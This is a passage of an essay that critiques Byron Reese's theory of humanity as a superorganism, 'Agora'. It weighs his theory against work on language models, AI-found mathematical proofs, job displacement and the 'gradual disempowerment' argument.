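Ur, however, is a poor example of one creature that includes all of humanity. Around the time of Gilgamesh, people near the coast of Peru were building the city of Caral, and the inhabitants of the two cities did not know of each other. By Reese's tests there were at least two Agoras, which could become one only when ships, and later cables, joined the continents. Reese therefore needs something like Dawson's networks to explain how many early cities became a single creature.

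The idea closest to Reese's genome comes from *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, in which Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) propose that a language model does for human culture roughly what DNA does for a cell. DNA preserves useful patterns of the cell's activity in compressed form, without containing the activity itself. A language model similarly preserves "fossils" of what people have expressed, without the lives that gave those expressions meaning. The patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them, and the results then feed back into culture. Pourdavood and colleagues therefore value models as tools for self-reflection and generating hypotheses, rather than as rivals to human intelligence.

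Their account improves on Reese and Hurt's because it includes a reader. DNA does nothing until a cell's machinery reads it. But people are no longer the only readers of what language models write. A computer can run a model's code, and a proof checker can verify its proofs, before any person reads them.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, tell a history much like Reese's but give AI a different place at the end of it. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy then built social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they served the economy, and Evans and colleagues judge that the system was more intelligent than he was. Reese could accept all of this.

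But they expect the next step to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Most of the minds in this society would not be biological, and intelligence would grow "like a city" rather than as one giant mind. As part of their evidence, they report that individual models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, simulate debates between different points of view, even when their training rewards only correct answers. Encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate.

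In this picture AI agents are members of the society, while for Reese they are equipment. Evans and colleagues don't claim that the society is an animal, so it doesn't matter to them which members are alive, but it matters a great deal to Reese. If an agent took over ordering flour for a Manhattan pizzeria, it would do the work of one of his human "cells". The city would get its pizza as before, but one of the parts supplying it would no longer belong to Agora.

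The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans but doubts the argument. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (March 2026), he replies that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. If the two now cancel out, neither people nor agents will get much further. Holme doesn't claim to know that they do. He wants researchers to find out before they go ahead, and to stop arguing from analogies with human society. The mathematics that AI systems produced the following autumn makes it unlikely that progress has stalled. His warning about analogies still holds, and it applies at least as much to Reese's argument, which starts from beehives.

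### Whether a language model is a database

Reese doubts that machines will ever have general intelligence. On This Anthro Life, he complained that people give language models names and tell stories about them as though they were alive. He called the models fancy databases that people can search.

A database can return only the records that someone put into it. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It can reproduce some passages, but it doesn't have room to store most of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

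To measure how much a parameter can hold, they trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns and which a model can therefore only memorise. The answer was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the larger model could store

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes,

or about one part in 2,000 of its training text. On real text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to learn general patterns.

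This estimate may be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues found in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that small models memorise many more invented facts when researchers train them for longer and choose the settings more carefully. But no model can store more than its file holds, and this model's 32-gigabyte file is less than half a percent of the size of its 7 terabytes of training text. Even the best compression programs shrink ordinary text only about tenfold, so the model cannot contain all the text it learned from.

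Shalizi (2026) offers a better version of Reese's view in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, which describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". Much of human culture follows formulas, such as the stock phrases of oral epics and the standard parts of scientific papers, and language models learn these formulas and use them to produce new text. In the version DeLong reposted, Shalizi grants that models produce things they could never have memorised. He still concludes that they are not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence".

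A good test is whether a model can solve a problem that nobody had solved. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

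PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how a statement about polynomials settles this. If the quantum computer looks at its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree *d* of at most 2*T*. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. The conjecture says that some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where the variance *v* measures how much the polynomial's value varies across inputs.

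An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads an influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, finds an influential bit in what remains, and repeats this until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer "yes". The number of bits it must read grows only as a power of *T*.

PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Some researchers had devoted their whole research programmes to the problem, but nobody had found a proof in 17 years, so no database contained one.

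"Retrieval and synthesis" describes the proof better than "database". The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and experts told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". But human mathematicians also extend earlier work. If that counts as synthesis, then synthesis includes a good deal of original problem-solving, and Shalizi's contrast between the two no longer holds. Aaronson doesn't know how much the system around the model contributed, but Lean only checks steps, so something else in the system had to propose them.

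Other AI proofs are even harder to explain as retrieval. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

In November OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, or grids of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω was 2. OpenAI's proof shows that ω is exactly 9/4, so a search of expert opinion would probably have returned the wrong answer.

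These proofs make it hard to treat language models only as Agora's memory, because the models also do some of its thinking. Reese argues that Agora makes pencils, since no single person can make one. By the same reasoning, Agora proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. But an AI system found the proof, so Reese must either count that system as part of Agora or accept that some of the abilities he credits to Agora don't come from people alone.

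## Whether being part of Agora protects people from displacement by AI

If AI systems can supply some of the abilities that Reese credits to Agora, people may wonder how long Agora will need them. Reese is not worried. He doesn't set out his reasons in one place, but his interviews suggest this argument:

1. Agora consists of people. Reese states this on This Anthro Life.
2. Technology amplifies people and is not itself part of Agora. He states this in the same interview.
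3. Machines cannot have general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He states this as a belief in *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity*.
4. There will therefore always be work that only people can do. He states this in an interview with the Virginia Economic Review.
5. So AI will extend people rather than replace them, and Agora will go on needing them. Reese says the first half of this about jobs. The second half is an inference from his theory.

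The idea of Agora adds surprisingly little to this argument. If machines can never do what people do, they cannot fully replace people, whether or not people form a larger creature. The theory needs another reason why Agora would keep its people if machines can do what people do.

### Whether machines could have general intelligence

In *The Fourth Age*, a Squirro podcast interview that shares its title with his book on AI, Reese says that disagreements about AI come down to whether people are machines. If they are, he says, someone will eventually build a mechanical person, whose abilities will then double every two years. If they aren't, no machine can ever do what a person does.

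The second claim doesn't follow. A horse may be more than a machine, but tractors still replaced horses on farms, because ploughing didn't require whatever else a horse has. Reese needs to show that human work requires the part of a person that isn't mechanical. He suggests that intelligence depends on consciousness, and points out that a thermometer can measure temperature but cannot feel warm. The example is awkward for him, because a thermometer measures temperature better than a person who can feel warm.

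His other reason, which he gave to Dawson, is that something emergent in people cannot be reproduced in a "fab", a factory that makes computer chips. But his favourite example of emergence is a clock, and factories make clocks. He adds that he doesn't know whether the emergence in people is weak or strong. In weak emergence, the abilities of the whole follow from the parts and their arrangement, even if nobody could have predicted them, so copying the arrangement should copy the abilities. In strong emergence, the abilities don't follow from the parts and their arrangement even in principle. That would make a mind very hard to design, but it wouldn't show that chips cannot produce one, since nobody could explain why nerve cells produce one either.

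Reese makes computers an exception to emergence, which is odd because he finds it almost everywhere else, including in cells, hives, cities and perhaps groups of Agoras. By his definition, language models already have emergent abilities, because no single parameter can write a sentence.

Reese calls his view an intuition and says he could be wrong. He also reports that few people who work on AI share it. All but three of the 118 guests on his podcast told him that general intelligence was possible. One dissenter thought that a single nerve cell might be more complicated than a supercomputer, and another said that machines have no souls. When Reese asks general audiences whether they are machines, only about 20% say yes. He concludes that experts' frightening predictions rest on the assumption that people are machines, which most people don't share. But neither group's opinion on that question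 is good evidence of what computers can do.

The performance of AI systems is better evidence. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that a machine can solve a very hard problem, but general intelligence also requires range, so Reese can still argue that present models lack it. However, he claims that machines will *never* have it, and the shortcomings of present models cannot establish that. A model can also take over someone's work even if it can't do anything else.

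### Jobs

Machines without general intelligence have displaced workers for centuries. Reese notes that 90% of people once worked at growing food, and now 2% do. He finds this history reassuring because the people who left farming found other work.

He gives his fullest account of jobs in the Virginia Economic Review interview, which dates from around 2021. He estimates that half of all jobs disappear every 50 years, which means that the share lost in a year is

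1 − 0.5^(1/50) ≈ 1.4%.

Technology destroys low-skilled jobs and creates highly skilled ones, and everyone moves up a step. A new job as a geneticist goes to a college professor, not a fast-food worker. A high school teacher then takes the professor's job, a substitute teacher takes the high school job, and so on down the line.

This can work well when change is slow. At Reese's rate, about 24% of jobs would disappear in 20 years, and many of the people in them would retire anyway. If the rate doubled, far more people would have to change occupations mid-career. The story also depends on machines starting at the bottom, but AI systems already do skilled work, such as producing pictures and drafting contracts. A graphic designer who loses her job to software can move up only if there is a better job that she can do and the software can't. Otherwise she may move down a notch and compete with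 the people already there.

Reese is right that it is easier to see the jobs a technology will destroy than the ones it will create. Someone who saw a web browser in 1996 might have predicted trouble for travel agents, stockbrokers and newspapers, but not the arrival of Etsy, Airbnb or Uber. But those new companies hired people because they had work that computers couldn't do. AI will probably create new kinds of work too, but this will help workers only if employers need people to do it.

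Some of Reese's other evidence is weaker. He challenges people to name one job that technology has eliminated in the past five years, but an occupation can lose many of its workers without disappearing, as happened with travel agents. He also says there are more bank tellers now than before cash machines. That was true for decades, because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking.

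Reese also says reporters misread a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which he thinks found that 47% of the *things people do* at work could be automated. In fact, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Reese is right, though, that they didn't predict all those jobs would disappear.

Reese expects human work to move towards relationships, "which computers cannot do". A bank teller, for example, spends less time counting notes and more time discussing student loans. Many customers prefer a person, but some people already describe AI models as close friends, and others have AI romantic partners. Reese has noticed how easily such attachments form, remarking on This Anthro Life that people whose robot vacuum cleaner breaks want the same one back, not a replacement.

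Reese's basic argument is that making people more productive is always good. He says that tying one arm behind every worker's back would create jobs, but badly paid ones, whereas giving everyone a third arm would make them more productive. Yet he concedes that workers may not benefit from their higher productivity. If new software lets a checkout worker serve twice as many customers, her hourly pay doesn't double, and "whoever owns the technology generally gets to pocket the increases". This is a large concession, because a person can keep a job and still lose much of her share of what the economy produces.

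Reese nevertheless predicts a growing shortage of people. He reckons that if all AI development stopped tomorrow, it would take about 30 years to do everything people already know how to do with it. But a backlog of work keeps people employed only if machines cannot clear it themselves, so this prediction also depends on there being things only people can do.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a better case for optimism, which doesn't depend on what people are made of. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He still expects jobs to change radically, and acknowledges that a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, could overturn his framework. Reese doesn't appear to have published a new position on jobs in 2025 or 2026. His speakers' bureau, Thinking Heads, offers an undated talk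 called "How Robots Create Human Jobs".

### Whether Agora needs its people

If Reese is wrong and machines can eventually do nearly all human work, people might still hope that Agora would keep them, as a body keeps its cells.

But bodies discard cells all the time. A human body replaces roughly 330 billion of them a day. Honeybee colonies discard members too. In autumn, when there are no more queens to mate with, the workers drive the drones out of the hive, and the drones starve or freeze. This is good for the colony, which would otherwise feed its winter honey to bees that do no work. If Agora resembles a hive, people without work have reason to worry.

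One could reply that a superorganism may discard individuals and still need their kind, just as a body replaces old cells with new ones and a colony raises more drones in spring. This is a fair reply, but it offers no comfort to a particular worker. It also assumes that nothing else can do the job, though artificial parts can replace living ones, as metal hips do in the human body.

Reese could also say that a society of machines would no longer be Agora, since by his definition Agora consists of people. But people could still lose their jobs to machines, and Agora would then have shrunk or died while the factories kept running.

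Depending on Agora doesn't protect people either. If anything, being unable to leave makes them easier to exploit. A hunter-gatherer who disliked his band could walk away and feed himself, but an unemployed accountant in Manhattan can't live off the land. Strikes work because the employer needs the workers, and they work best when the workers can get by without the employer for a while.

Agora can also depend on people without needing any particular person. Reese means to encourage ordinary people when he says that no genius bee carries the hive, but his point also implies that the hive can spare almost any bee. A colony survives the death of a forager because thousands of others can do the same work.

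The purpose that Reese gives Agora, deflecting an asteroid, doesn't protect people either, because a sufficiently capable machine might do this too. If what matters is that the planet survives, it makes no difference who or what deflects the asteroid. This objection is not Reese's own. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. People designed the mission and chose the target, but the spacecraft steered itself for the last four hours.

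Reese's asteroid story even gives a reason to worry about intelligent machines. If he is right that several intelligent species would probably blow up their planet, then machines with general intelligence would be dangerous, because they would in effect be a second intelligent species. Reese avoids this conclusion only because he thinks such machines are impossible.

Reese would surely object that people matter for reasons other than asteroids. On the podcast Austin Next, he imagined humanity spreading to a billion planets, each with a billion people free to live their best possible lives. This hope is attractive, but it depends on what people choose. Nothing about superorganisms makes it likely, since the cells in a body don't get to live their best possible lives.

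Reese doesn't promise that Agora will look after anyone. He told Dawson about the rugby players whose plane crashed in the Andes in 1972. When one of them heard on the radio that the search was over, he told the others it was good news, because it meant they would get out on their own. Reese concludes that no help is coming and that people must help one another.

### Economies and states without human labour

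Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They agree with Reese that people belong to large systems that nobody fully controls, such as economies, states and cultures. But they argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence without any machine rebelling or even disobeying an instruction.

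In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people have money to buy coffee because someone needs their work. If machines replace that work, money no longer goes to workers by default, and producers have less reason to make what people want.

States depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please its citizens. This comparison is a problem for Reese because oil can make a government less dependent on its people despite having no intelligence. AI could do the same without being able to do everything a person can.

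Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroys the community that holds it tends to die out too, as a parasite may die with its host. If AI systems can keep ideas in circulation, this limit on how much culture can harm people weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push everyone toward replacing people with AI. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which makes that outcome more likely.

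Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one milder than the other. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence over an economy that increasingly serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. In their simplified model of the transition, wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete because too many people compete for too few tasks. If this is right, rising wages in the early years would fit both Reese's account and Kulveit's, so we could not use them to decide between the two.

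Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed the machines' profits and shared them out, people would depend on it for income while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, compares such remedies to a shell game, because people who study the economy expect the state to solve the problem and people who study the state look to culture, but a falling need for humans weakens all three at once. This is a good reason not to rely on one institution, but it doesn't show that redistribution must fail. Pensioners vote, and governments pay them although most no longer work. But the state still needs the labour of the workers they live among, including their children and grandchildren.

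Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on the assumption that institutions today serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that assumption. If it is too generous, their account of what AI would change needs re-examining, and so do the remedies based on that account.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and hardly any resistance. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring the bank down, and the belief that AI will take everyone's work could likewise provoke a political upheaval well before AI can take it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He argues that steady decline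 is only one possible future, but doesn't predict that people will win.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies enriched by AI to use their money to weaken that resistance through politics and culture. Jedlička is right that this outcome isn't inevitable, because workers and voters have won such fights before by refusing to cooperate until they got better terms. Such fights are hard to reconcile with Reese's comparison of people to the two hands of one body. A worker whose employer can replace her with software has a conflict of interest with that employer, and she may do better to join a union than to think of them both as part of Agora.
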